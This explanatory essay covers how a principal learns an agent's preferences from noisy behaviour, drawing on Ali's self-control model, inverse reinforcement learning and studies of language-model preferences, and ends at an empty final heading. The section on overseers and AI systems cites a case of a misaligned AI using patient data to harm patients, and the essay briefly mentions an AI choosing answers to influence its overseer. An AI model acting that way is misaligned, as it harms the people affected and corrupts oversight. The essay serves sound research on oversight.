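# Can a principal reliably bind an agent whose preferences must be learned from noisy behaviour?

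## Binding an agent whose preferences are unknown

In economics, a principal is a party that depends on the decisions of another party, the agent, as a firm depends on its managers or a bank on its loan officers. The agent usually knows more about the case at hand and usually wants something slightly different, so the principal must decide how much to leave to the agent and how much to fix in advance. Economists call this the delegation problem. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the large literature on it to work by Bengt Holmström in 1980.

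The problem is harder when the principal does not know how far the agent's preferences depart from its own. It has only the agent's behaviour to go on, which is a noisy guide because a sensible agent and a lazy one may both turn down the same job. Over many rounds, the principal ought to be able to tell them apart by the pattern of their choices. Can a principal that watches for long enough arrive at the restrictions it would have chosen had it known the agent's preferences from the start?

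A principal cannot always reliably bind an agent whose preferences it must learn from noisy behaviour. The central formal answer comes from *Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011), which models a person learning from experience how far to trust his own later choices. A principal that trusts the agent too much keeps giving it choices and observing the results, so with probability 1 it eventually corrects the mistake. A principal that trusts the agent too little may stop giving it any choice, and then it gets no new evidence that could correct its belief. It can escape this trap if it has restrictions that control the worst agents but leave better ones some choice. Ali proves for two broad classes of model that, with such restrictions, even an impatient principal ends up with the payoff of a fully informed one. Without them, the principal's payoff approaches that level only as the principal becomes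 perfectly patient. These results assume that the agent ignores how its behaviour affects later restrictions, so they don't cover an agent that behaves well to win more freedom.

### Types, beliefs and patience

The agent's *type* is the fixed, hidden feature that determines its preferences: in a loan officer, for instance, how much he cares about the bank's losses. Anything else that makes his behaviour vary, such as the mix of applicants on a given day, is *noise*. The principal does not see the type. It holds a *belief*, which is a probability for each type the agent might have, and it revises that belief as it observes the agent. Bayes' rule governs the revision. With only two types, good and bad, the rule is easiest to state in odds:

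odds of the good type after an observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation from a good type ÷ probability of it from a bad type)

Suppose the principal starts at even odds and sees an action that a good type takes three times as often as a bad one. The odds become 3 to 1, so the probability of the good type rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An action that both types are equally likely to take does not change the belief. When the agent has only one permitted action, the principal therefore learns nothing from observing it, because both types do the same thing.

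Learning often lowers the principal's payoff now and raises it later, so it matters how much weight the principal gives to the future. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to a payoff one period away. A payoff t periods away has weight δ^t. At δ = 0.9, a payoff ten periods away keeps about 35% of its value, while at δ = 0.5 it keeps about 0.1%. Economists call a party with a low discount factor impatient.

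### The value of a free agent and of a bound one

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, a working paper by Shefrin and Thaler (1978), illustrates both the value and the risk of discretion with the example of a bank owner who decides on loans himself. He runs each application through a credit-scoring program and also interviews the applicant. The interview is expensive, but it picks up things that a form misses, such as nervousness at a particular question, and the better decisions more than cover the expense. He then hires an employee who judges applicants exactly as well as he does. The owner may now be better off dropping the interview and having the employee follow the score alone. The interview would be just as informative, but the employee does not keep the profits and may become careless, lazy or dishonest.

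*Flexibility* means leaving the choice to the agent. It is valuable because the agent can respond to circumstances that the principal does not observe. *Binding* means limiting or steering the agent's choice before it acts, by removing options or by attaching rewards and penalties. It is valuable because the agent would use some of its information in ways the principal dislikes. The pure scoring rule is an example of *full binding*, which leaves the agent one permitted action in every circumstance. Under *partial binding*, the agent's action can still vary. For example, the bank's owner could let the employee overrule the score only for borderline applicants, or bar him from deciding on loans to friends and relatives.

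A principal that binds an agent too tightly rules out choices the agent would have made well, as when the bank turns away a borrower whom an interview would have shown to be sound. If the rules are too loose, the agent can use its freedom against the principal, as when an employee has the bank lend to his cousin. The bank will find out about the bad loan when the cousin defaults, but it will probably never learn what happened to the borrower it refused. These two losses are central to the model that He and colleagues build.

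How much freedom a principal should give an agent depends on how far their preferences differ. In the model of He and colleagues, the principal's best action rises with the circumstances, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent always wants an action that is higher by a fixed, known gap. The principal does not know how likely each circumstance is, so it judges a rule by the largest loss the rule could cause. If it must name a single set of permitted actions, it does best to allow the whole range when the gap is at most one half and to dictate the midpoint when the gap is larger. A principal that does not know the gap therefore cannot tell which of these to choose.

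The principal can use a rule that gives the best guarantee for every gap up to some ceiling. One such rule, found by He and colleagues, always offers a low default action and sets the limits of any further discretion at random. The principal doesn't need to find out what the agent is like, but the rule also gives it no way to benefit from discovering that the agent is a good one. To benefit, it would need a rule that responds to what it learns about the agent.

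### The planner and the doer

Ali's model descends from research on self-control, in which the principal and the agent are the same person at different times. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person who discounts the future at anything other than a constant rate will generally make a plan today and abandon it later, even if everything turns out as he expected. Such a person, Strotz wrote, "may learn to distrust his future behaviour, and may do something about it". He can precommit, either irrevocably or by setting up a penalty for his later self, or he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He explained that people do not precommit more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities,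 and will give something up to keep their options open.

Shefrin and Thaler thought this account incomplete. They pointed out that a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner has no reason to buy fish at three unless he regards his afternoon preference as the right one. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981), they therefore modelled a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer considers only current utility, while the planner is concerned with utility over a lifetime (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017). The planner can impose rules on the doers or change their incentives, much as the bank's owner can with his employee.

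Splitting the person into a planner and a doer also makes the planner's preferences the standard for judging whether a restriction is too tight or too loose, whatever the doer thinks. The same convention applies to principals and agents in general. This is a substantial assumption, because the mathematics does not show that the principal's preferences are better.

These models did not explain how the planner comes to know the doer. Ali observes that most later work on self-control assumes people either foresee their own weakness perfectly or expect none. An intermediate version assumes they are certain of a particular degree of weakness that is smaller than the true one. In all three cases the modeller fixes the belief, and experience need not change it. In Ali's model, the Planner is the principal and the Doer is the agent. The Planner starts out knowing the direction of the Doer's temptation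 but not its strength, and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs based on what the Doer does.

### Binding the agent and binding oneself

Ali uses "commitment" to mean the restrictions that a principal places on an agent. Elsewhere in economics, the word often means that a principal keeps to a policy it has announced, even when it would later prefer a different one.

Strotz opens his article with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his crew to tie him up before the ship reaches the Sirens, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The ropes restrict what he can do once he hears the Sirens, but only if the crew follow his earlier order over his later one. Shefrin and Thaler make the same point about money when they write that an annuity does not restrain a person who can still borrow at will.

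The principal often has to bind itself as well as learn which restrictions to place on the agent. A limit that the principal waives whenever the agent complains restricts very little. If the principal promises more freedom in return for a good record, an agent that thinks ahead will respond only if it expects the principal to keep the promise. Most of these problems don't arise in Ali's model, because the principal chooses its restrictions again in every period and each restriction holds until the period ends. The agent in the model also doesn't look ahead, so promises would have no effect on it.

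### An overseer and an AI system

The same structure describes an overseer who sets the permissions of an AI system. The overseer, who may be a developer, a user or a regulator, is the principal, and the system is the agent. The permissions bind the system by limiting which tools it may use, how much it may spend and which actions it may take without a person's approval. The system can take in details of a task that the overseer has no time to inspect, and its aims may differ from the overseer's by an unknown amount.

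Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who must limit an AI's discretion without knowing whether it shares the designer's objective. In their leading case, the AI picks which patients receive a treatment. Detailed patient data help a well-aligned system find the people who would benefit, but also help a misaligned one find the people whom the treatment would harm. The designer sets the limits once, in advance, without trying to infer the AI's preferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) sketches a version with learning, in which a principal repeatedly decides whether to act or delegate, and updates its estimate of the agent from the results. In preliminary simulations, a standard trial-and-error algorithm converged on the best policy. The paper recommends such methods for low-stakes or repeatable tasks, but not for single decisions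 with large consequences, where the first error may already do too much harm.

### A numerical example

Ali's simplest model has one activity, one decision in each period and two types of agent. Ali states the model algebraically, and the numbers here are illustrative.

The activity is worth b = 0.7 to the principal each time it takes place. Its cost s changes from period to period and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal earns 0.7 − s if the activity takes place and nothing otherwise, so it wants the activity done whenever s is below 0.7. Ali gives exercise as one example, where the health benefit is the same every day but the effort required varies.

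The principal must choose before anyone knows the cost. It can order the activity, which then takes place whatever the cost, or leave the choice to the agent, which decides after seeing the cost. Ali's principal can also forbid the activity, but never does, because the benefit exceeds the average cost of 0.5. An agent with a free choice does the activity only when the cost s is below θb, where b is the benefit and θ, the agent's type, measures how much of the benefit it takes into account. θ is 0.2 for a bad type and 0.9 for a good type.

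| | Highest cost at which the activity should or does take place |
|---|---|
| Principal's preference | 0.70 |
| Good type, left free | 0.63 |
| Bad type, left free | 0.14 |

Both types act less often than the principal wants, though the good type falls only slightly short. At a cost of 0.05 both types act, and at 0.40 only the good type does. At 0.66 neither acts, although the principal would want the activity done. The principal observes whether the agent acted but not the cost, so a refusal may come from a bad type or from a good type facing a high cost.

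Ali's example requires b to lie between the values of 1/(2 − θ) for the bad type and the good type, which are about 0.56 and 0.91 here, so 0.7 qualifies. Within that range, a principal that knew it had the bad type would order the activity, and one that knew it had the good type would leave the choice open. Outside the range, the same decision would be best for both types, so the principal would have no use for information about the agent.

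The principal initially assigns a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, to the agent being the good type. The agent's type never changes. In each period, the principal chooses whether to order the activity or leave the agent free, discounting later periods by a factor δ. When free, the agent compares the cost with θb and ignores what the principal will infer from its choice.

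## What noisy behaviour reveals about preferences

Costs in the numerical example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the cost thresholds of 0.63 and 0.14 mean that a free agent acts in 63% of periods if it is the good type and 14% if it is the bad type. Suppose for now that the principal leaves the agent free in every period and keeps watching, although a principal that is harmed by the agent's bad decisions may prefer to stop sooner.

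### Noise that averages out

If the agent acts in the first period, Bayes' rule multiplies the principal's initial odds of 4 to 1 that the agent is good by 0.63 ÷ 0.14 = 4.5. The odds become 18 to 1, and the probability of the good type rises from 80% to about 95%. If the agent refuses, the multiplier is 0.37 ÷ 0.86 = 0.43, and the probability falls to about 63%. A good agent refuses 37% of the time, so the principal will sometimes lose confidence in one.

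Over many periods the gains outweigh the losses. This is easiest to see with the logarithm of the odds, because each action then adds a fixed amount and each refusal subtracts one. When the agent is good, the average change per observation is

0.63 × ln(0.63 ÷ 0.14) + 0.37 × ln(0.37 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 0.64

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At 0.64 nats per observation, the principal's odds rise from 4:1 to 1,000:1 in about nine periods on average. When the agent is bad, the log odds fall a little more slowly, by about 0.51 per period.

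If 30% of the principal's records show the opposite of what the agent did, a good agent appears to act with probability 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.552, and a bad one with probability 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.356. The average evidence from a good agent falls to about 0.08 nats, an eighth of what it was, and the principal needs about 70 periods instead of nine. The principal still learns which type it faces, because the share of recorded actions settles near 55% for a good agent and near 36% for a bad one. The records would be useless only at an error rate of one half, where both shares would be 50%.

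The agent's type is *identified* when different types produce different long-run patterns of observations. The principal needs more data to tell types apart when their patterns differ only slightly, and can't tell them apart with any amount of data when the patterns are the same.

### When a bad agent looks like a good one facing high costs

So far the principal has known the range of costs, but Ali drops this assumption in a variant of his model. Costs either run from 0 to 1, as before, or are all higher by b times the difference between the two types' values of θ. With the example's numbers the shift is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.49, so the higher range runs from 0.49 to 1.49. The principal does not know which range applies and never learns what the activity cost in any past period.

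| Probability that a free agent acts | Low costs (0 to 1) | High costs (0.49 to 1.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Good type | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Bad type | 0.14 | 0 |

An agent that acts in 14% of periods may be a bad agent facing low costs or a good agent facing high costs. The principal should order the activity in the first case and leave the agent free in the second. In the first case, ordering the activity earns the principal 0.20 per period, compared with 0.09 if the agent is left free. In the second, ordering it loses 0.29 per period, because the activity usually costs more than it is worth, while leaving the agent free earns 0.02.

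However long the principal watches, the odds between these two explanations stay where its initial beliefs put them, because both give every sequence of choices the same probability. Suppose it started with a 10% chance of high costs and, as before, an 80% chance of the good type. Once it has seen enough to rule out the other two combinations, it assigns about 31% to a good agent with high costs and 69% to a bad agent with low costs. The expected payoff per period is then 0.07 from leaving the agent free and 0.05 from giving an order, so the principal leaves the agent free. If the agent is in fact bad and costs are low, this mistake lowers the principal's payoff by 0.11 in every period for ever.

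Ali's Proposition 3 states the result generally for a principal that cares only about the current period. If the principal starts with enough confidence in the agent and thinks high costs are likely enough, it always leaves a bad agent free when costs are low. It would eventually bind the same agent if it knew either the range of costs or the agent's type. This is an exception to the rule that a principal eventually corrects excessive trust, because that rule depends on the principal knowing the range of costs the agent faces.

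Information about payoffs fixes this failure. In the example, one reliable report of a cost below 0.49 rules out the high range, and nearly half of the costs in the low range are below 0.49. Ali notes that informative signals about payoffs, even imperfect ones, reveal the range of costs in the long run. If the signals arrive late, the principal may be too lenient, but only temporarily. He suggests that new health club members are in this position, because they have to learn how weak their self-control is while also learning how much good the exercise does them.

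### Errors that many runs share

The overseer of an AI system can often collect observations much faster than a bank can, by running the same system thousands of times. Repetition removes errors that are independent from one run to the next. It does nothing about an error that affects every run in the same way, such as a phrase in the instructions that pushes the system towards one answer. For an average over n runs,

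variance of the average = variance of the shared error + (variance of one run's own error ÷ n)

If an agent acts 63% of the time, a single observation has a standard deviation of about 0.48. Averaging over 100 runs reduces this to about 0.05, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to about 0.005. But if the test conditions, such as the wording, also shift all the results together with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average's standard deviation can't fall below 0.10, however many runs there are. The overseer would do better to spread 2,500 runs over 25 wordings than to run one wording a million times. If the wordings have independent errors, the average over all 25 has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

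*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a shared influence of this kind in language models, which had to choose one of two answers to each of 18 dilemmas. Translating the dilemmas into English moved the choice profiles of eight models by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six choices. More runs in either language would only have measured the answers in that language more precisely.

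Some models also tend to pick an option because of its position. The usual remedy is to ask each question in both orders and average the answers. A model that always picks the first option then scores exactly 50%, which looks the same as indifference. The paper leaves DeepSeek out of the language comparison because it kept choosing the same position regardless of which option was there.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

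In computer science, inferring an agent's aims from its actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each step, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total score. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers have mostly wanted to use it to learn what people want so that machines can help them, but the mathematics is the same for any observed agent.

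The observer needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent with a given reward function behaves. The simplest is that the agent always takes the best action. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows for noise by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where a higher β means a more reliable agent. In a single choice between two options, the observed frequency reveals only β multiplied by the difference in value, so the observer can't distinguish a strong preference acted on unreliably from a weak one acted on reliably. For example, a frequency of 63% fits both β = 1 with a difference of 0.53 and β = 10 with a difference of 0.053.

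*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which reward functions remain possible under the standard behavioural models. Skalse and Abate prove that the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it was learned, but they cannot guarantee this in a new environment. A courier who always takes the same bridge may like the bridge or may only want the quickest way across. Both explanations predict the same route now, but they predict different routes if a quicker tunnel opens.

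A principal can learn only a limited amount from a restricted agent. Relaxing a restriction gives the agent new options, and two explanations that agreed about the old options may disagree about the new ones. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining observations of the agent from several environments can narrow down the possible reward functions.

The observer may also have the wrong behavioural model. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong idea of what the agent's actions do, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. For example, suppose an agent is indifferent between a payoff of 1 now and an unknown payoff 50 periods away. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will infer that the later payoff is worth about 13 when it arrives,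 while one who assumes 0.90 will infer about 194.

A principal with a wrong model of the noise can become certain of something false. Suppose a third of its records are wrong, but it treats them all as correct. A bad agent then appears to act 38% of the time, while the principal expects 14% from a bad agent and 63% from a good one. Each recorded action adds 1.50 to the log odds that the agent is good, and each recorded refusal subtracts 0.84, so the average change is 0.38 × 1.50 − 0.62 × 0.84 ≈ 0.05. Because this average is positive, the principal grows more confident over time that the bad agent is good. If it knew the error rate, it would reach the right answer from the same records.

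In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) studies a wrong model of this sort with an agent much like Ali's Planner and Doer. The agent has a fast system that values immediate pleasure and a deliberate system that has longer-term aims but needs mental effort to overrule the fast one. In his example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The fast system values the doughnut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while the deliberate system values them at −1 and 1. The dieter takes the smoothie if the deliberate system's gain of 2 is at least ψ, the disutility of overruling the fast system.

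When the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, both systems discount the outcome, the fast one more heavily. With discount factors of 0.5 for the fast system and 0.9 for the other, he picks the smoothie for tomorrow as long as ψ is at most 2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 3.6. So at ψ = 3, he eats the doughnut today but orders the smoothie for tomorrow.

An observer who assumes a single, consistent reward function cannot explain both choices well. Peysakhovich shows that this assumption can lead the observer to misjudge the person's goals and recommend help that leaves the person worse off. He also adapts a standard algorithm to the two-system model, and the adapted version infers the goals correctly.

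### Telling preferences from mistakes

Peysakhovich's observer succeeds because it knows what kind of irrationality to expect. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer without this knowledge. They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", a procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. (This planner is unrelated to Ali's Planner, who is the principal.) They otherwise make the observer's task easy by assuming that it knows the environment and can already predict what the agent will do in every situation.

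Every reward function fits an agent's observed behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. An agent that behaves kindly may want to be kind, or it may want to be cruel and be mistaken at every step about how to do so. Observing the agent in more environments can resolve the more familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, but it may not resolve this one.

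Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably reveal its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the agent has no preferences and just happens to behave this way. In another, it earns a point for doing exactly what it does. Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour. A program can also reverse the signs of both the reward function and the planner with hardly any extra code, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

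The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to say why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is longer, and their results also depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language.

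In the running example, the bad type acts when the cost is below 0.14, because it counts only a fifth of the benefit of 0.7. An agent that counts the whole benefit but thinks every cost is five times its true size would do the same. A principal could try to tell them apart by offering a bonus of 0.1 for acting, which would raise the bad type's threshold to 0.24 and the mistaken agent's only to 0.16. However, an agent that exaggerates bonuses as much as costs would again behave exactly like the bad type. Each new test rules out some explanations, but one can always construct another that fits the behaviour.

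In this case the principal can decide whether to order the activity without knowing which type of agent it has, because every type acts at the same costs. But it would need to know the type before choosing a remedy, because accurate information about costs would correct the agent that exaggerates them but not the bad type.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that preferences can still be inferred from behaviour with a small number of "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and their judgements often agree. In an earlier post, *What does an imperfect agent want?* (Stuart Armstrong, 2016), Armstrong leaned towards identifying people's biases explicitly and correcting for them, if possible by some automated method.

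*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes the more general assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. An observer who assumes this will expect certain kinds of mistake, such as following a habit to save the effort of planning, and will give more weight to choices a person has thought about longer. The observer would also have reason to doubt that anyone gets everything exactly backwards, since such a person would have to work out the best action to avoid it. The paper claims only that the assumption may avoid the problem. The assumption would be less secure for an AI system, whose mistakes need not resemble those of people.

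*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives some idea of how well an observer can predict people's choices in practice. In its experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, predicted each person's choices in 13 further problems. It was right 74% of the time using the earlier choices and 71% using the written instructions, compared with 50% for guessing. Two earlier choices were enough to match its accuracy with the instructions.

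The model did worse with people whose choices departed more often from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The new problems were also deliberately similar to the old ones, so the experiment did not test whether the model could predict the same people's choices in an unfamiliar setting.

### How stable are an AI system's preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" may mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. A principal that sets restrictions needs only the disposition, so it doesn't have to settle whether an AI system likes anything. It does need the disposition to be stable, because past behaviour is a guide to the future only if the agent's type stays the same. If the system's choices depend on how someone words the question, the principal may be learning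 about the wording. (A system that chose its answers in order to influence the principal would pose a further problem.)

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models choose consistently. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

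Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for noise. In their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. Larger models fitted this description better and answered more consistently when the framing of a comparison changed. The researchers conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

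Their method averages out the effect of option order, which makes sense for estimating an overall ranking, but a principal also needs to know how large that effect is. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measures it for 30 models that choose between short-term and long-term options. When the question named no time horizon, 92% to 98% of answers stayed the same after the order changed, among the models for which the paper gives detailed figures. Order mattered more at some horizons, and for the Claude models it mattered most at 20 to 50 years. A test without a horizon would therefore overstate how consistent these models are on long-term questions.

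In a narrower setting, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose among financial assets that differed only in expected return and risk, and found their choices perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The paper adds that these stable preferences may still be wrong for the task a principal wants to delegate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the idea that one ranking describes a model best. If that is right, a principal would have to learn several rankings and when each one applies.

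In tests of this kind, a model usually does not have to act on the preference it states. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They favoured tasks whose ideal answers were close to what they write when given no topic. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the researchers say that the models' training objectives do not explain many of these preferences.

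In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They first repeated the approach of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, presented as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which version each entry came from.

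Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could recognise better work, since entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to make an effort. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

The experiment measured the quality of written work, so it doesn't show whether a model's rankings affect which actions it takes. Zhou and Ackerman mention a separate study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Still, a principal could have predicted the stated choices of the seven models in the experiment almost perfectly and got no better work by offering them what they had chosen.

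## When the cost of experimenting stops learning

The calculations so far assumed that the principal leaves the agent free in every period. This is a good way to learn about the agent, since a fully bound agent reveals nothing about its type, but it greatly reduces the principal's payoff if the agent is bad. *Costly experimentation* means giving up expected payoff now to obtain information. A principal will stop experimenting when it judges that the information isn't worth the payoff it gives up, and this may happen before it has learned what it needs to know.

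### How one refusal can end the learning

In the running example, a good agent left free acts in 63% of periods at an average cost of 0.315, so the principal earns 0.63 × (0.7 − 0.315) = 0.243 per period. A bad agent left free acts in 14% of periods at an average cost of 0.07, so the principal earns 0.14 × (0.7 − 0.07) = 0.088. If the principal orders the activity, it earns 0.200 with either type.

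| Principal's average payoff per period | Bad type | Good type |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the activity | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Leaves the agent free | 0.088 | 0.243 |
| Gain or loss from freedom | −0.112 | +0.043 |

The loss from freeing a bad agent is about 2.63 times the gain from freeing a good one. A principal that cares only about the current period therefore frees the agent only if the probability that it is good is at least about 0.724 (odds of 2.63 to 1). The principal initially puts this probability at 0.80, so it leaves the agent free in the first period.

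If the agent refuses, the principal's belief that the agent is good falls to about 0.63. The principal now expects only 0.186 from leaving the agent free, so it orders the activity instead. Both types of agent obey, so the principal learns nothing and its belief stays the same. It therefore gives the same order in every later period.

A good agent refuses in 37% of periods. The principal would have wanted most of these refusals, because the cost is above 0.70 in 30% of periods and between 0.63 and 0.70 in only 7%. The principal still counts all of them against the agent.

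The order of the agent's decisions also affects what the principal learns. If the agent acts in the first period, the principal's belief rises to about 0.95, and only three refusals in a row would then bring it below 0.724. Suppose a good agent would refuse once and act three times in its first four periods. If the refusal comes second, the principal sees all four decisions and ends up more than 99% sure that the agent is good, but if it comes first, the principal stops experimenting and never sees the agent act.

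This principal permanently binds about 42% of good agents, counting all the histories that end in binding. It leaves bad agents free for only 1.7 periods on average. A more confident principal binds good agents less often. One that starts out 99% sure that the agent is good will still bind it permanently if the agent's first five decisions are all refusals, which happens with 0.7% of good agents.

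### Adequate and complete learning

The principal can make the right choice without knowing the agent's type. When it binds a bad agent after one refusal, for example, it still thinks the agent is probably good. Learning is *complete* if the principal's belief converges on the agent's true type. It is *adequate* if the principal's payoff converges, with probability 1, to what it would earn if it knew the type. Ali calls learning *partial* when it is not adequate.

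Adequate learning is enough for a principal that only has to choose restrictions, because the same restrictions may be best for several types. In the example, ordering the activity is better than leaving the choice open for any agent that counts less than about 57% of the benefit. The principal loses nothing if it cannot tell an agent that counts 10% from one that counts 50%, since it would give both the same order.

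Learning in the example is adequate for the bad type and partial for the good type, because the principal's payoff from a good agent settles at 0.243 in some histories and at 0.200 in others. The principal could always learn the type, for example by leaving the agent free for a thousand periods whatever happens, but Ali's definition also requires that the principal find it worthwhile to do so.

### The cutoff between freedom and control

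A principal that looks ahead has a reason to tolerate some refusals, because what it learns now can improve its later decisions. Let μ be its probability that the agent is good, and V(μ) the total discounted payoff it can expect from that belief onwards if it always chooses well. With the numbers of the example, V(μ) is the larger of two amounts:

order the activity: 0.200 + δV(μ)

leave the agent free: 0.088 + 0.154μ + δ[p × V(μ⁺) + (1 − p) × V(μ⁻)]

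Here p = 0.14 + 0.49μ is the probability that a free agent acts, μ⁺ is the belief after an action and μ⁻ is the belief after a refusal. The function V appears on both sides of the equation because tomorrow's problem has the same form as today's. Standard results guarantee that exactly one function satisfies the equation, and that it is continuous and never falls as μ rises.

In the first line, the belief stays at μ after an order, so if ordering is best today, it is also best tomorrow. The principal's total is then 0.200 ÷ (1 − δ), whatever μ is. The total from leaving the agent free increases with μ, because a good agent earns more now and is more likely to justify further freedom. So as μ rises from 0 to 1, the principal switches only once, from ordering to leaving the agent free.

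This result is Ali's Proposition 1. The principal orders the activity if its belief is below a cutoff μ*, which is strictly between 0 and 1, and leaves the agent free otherwise. For a principal that ignores the future, μ* is the 0.724 calculated above. Any weight on the future lowers the cutoff, but never to 0, because a principal that is almost certain the agent is bad has too little to gain from checking.

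### Why a good agent can stay bound

Theorem 1 in Ali's article describes what happens in the long run. The argument begins with a general property of Bayes' rule, which is that a principal cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction. At a belief of 0.80, a free agent acts with probability 0.532 and refuses with probability 0.468, and the average of the two possible new beliefs is

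0.532 × 0.947 + 0.468 × 0.632 = 0.80

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The Martingale Convergence Theorem implies that a martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as a probability does, converges to some value with probability 1.

The belief can settle only by approaching certainty or by falling below the cutoff, where the principal stops observing and the belief stops moving. It cannot settle at 0.85 while the agent is free, for instance, because the next observation would move it to 0.96 or 0.71.

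If the agent is bad, each action or refusal multiplies the odds that it is good by an average of 0.14 × 4.5 + 0.86 × 0.43 = 1, so the odds have no tendency to rise. If they start at 4 to 1, the chance that they ever reach 400 to 1 is at most 1%, and the chance of 4,000 to 1 is at most 0.1%. The probability that they grow without limit is therefore 0, so the belief cannot approach certainty that the agent is good. It must eventually fall below the cutoff, and the principal then binds the agent permanently.

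Now suppose the agent is good. By the same reasoning, the principal cannot become certain that it is bad. But the principal binds the agent the first time its belief falls below the cutoff, and from any starting point short of certainty, a long enough run of refusals will push it that low. Such a run always has some probability, because a good agent sometimes meets high costs several times in a row. If no such run occurs, the principal's belief approaches 1 and the agent stays free for ever.

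A good agent therefore ends up either free, with the principal certain of its type, or bound for ever. Ali proves that both outcomes have positive probability if the principal's initial belief is at or above the cutoff. If the initial belief is below the cutoff, the principal binds the agent from the start and never learns anything about its type.

A principal in this model reasons without error. It knows that it may be binding a good agent, and it has worked out that the loss from finding out would exceed the value of the information to it.

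### What has to be true for misplaced trust to correct itself

The theorem is reassuring about bad agents, but only under conditions that the model builds in. One is that the principal survives the agent's lapses. In the example a bad agent costs it 0.112 per period on average, and no single refusal costs it more than 0.56, so it can afford to observe a few. (A lapse that ended the relationship would leave no later period in which to use the lesson.)

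The principal must also be able to see the agent's lapses. If nobody recorded whether the agent acted, the principal would learn no more by leaving the agent free than by binding it, and excessive trust could last as long as insufficient trust.

The principal must also be able to recognise a bad agent from what it observes, which may be impossible if it doesn't know the range of costs or misjudges how reliable its records are. If it initially gives the agent's true type a probability of 0, Bayes' rule will never raise that probability, whatever the agent does.

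The argument about good agents needs much weaker assumptions. If a principal has only two options and one reveals nothing, a finite run of bad luck is enough to leave it with the uninformative one. Partial binding would give it another way to keep learning.

### The same problem in pricing

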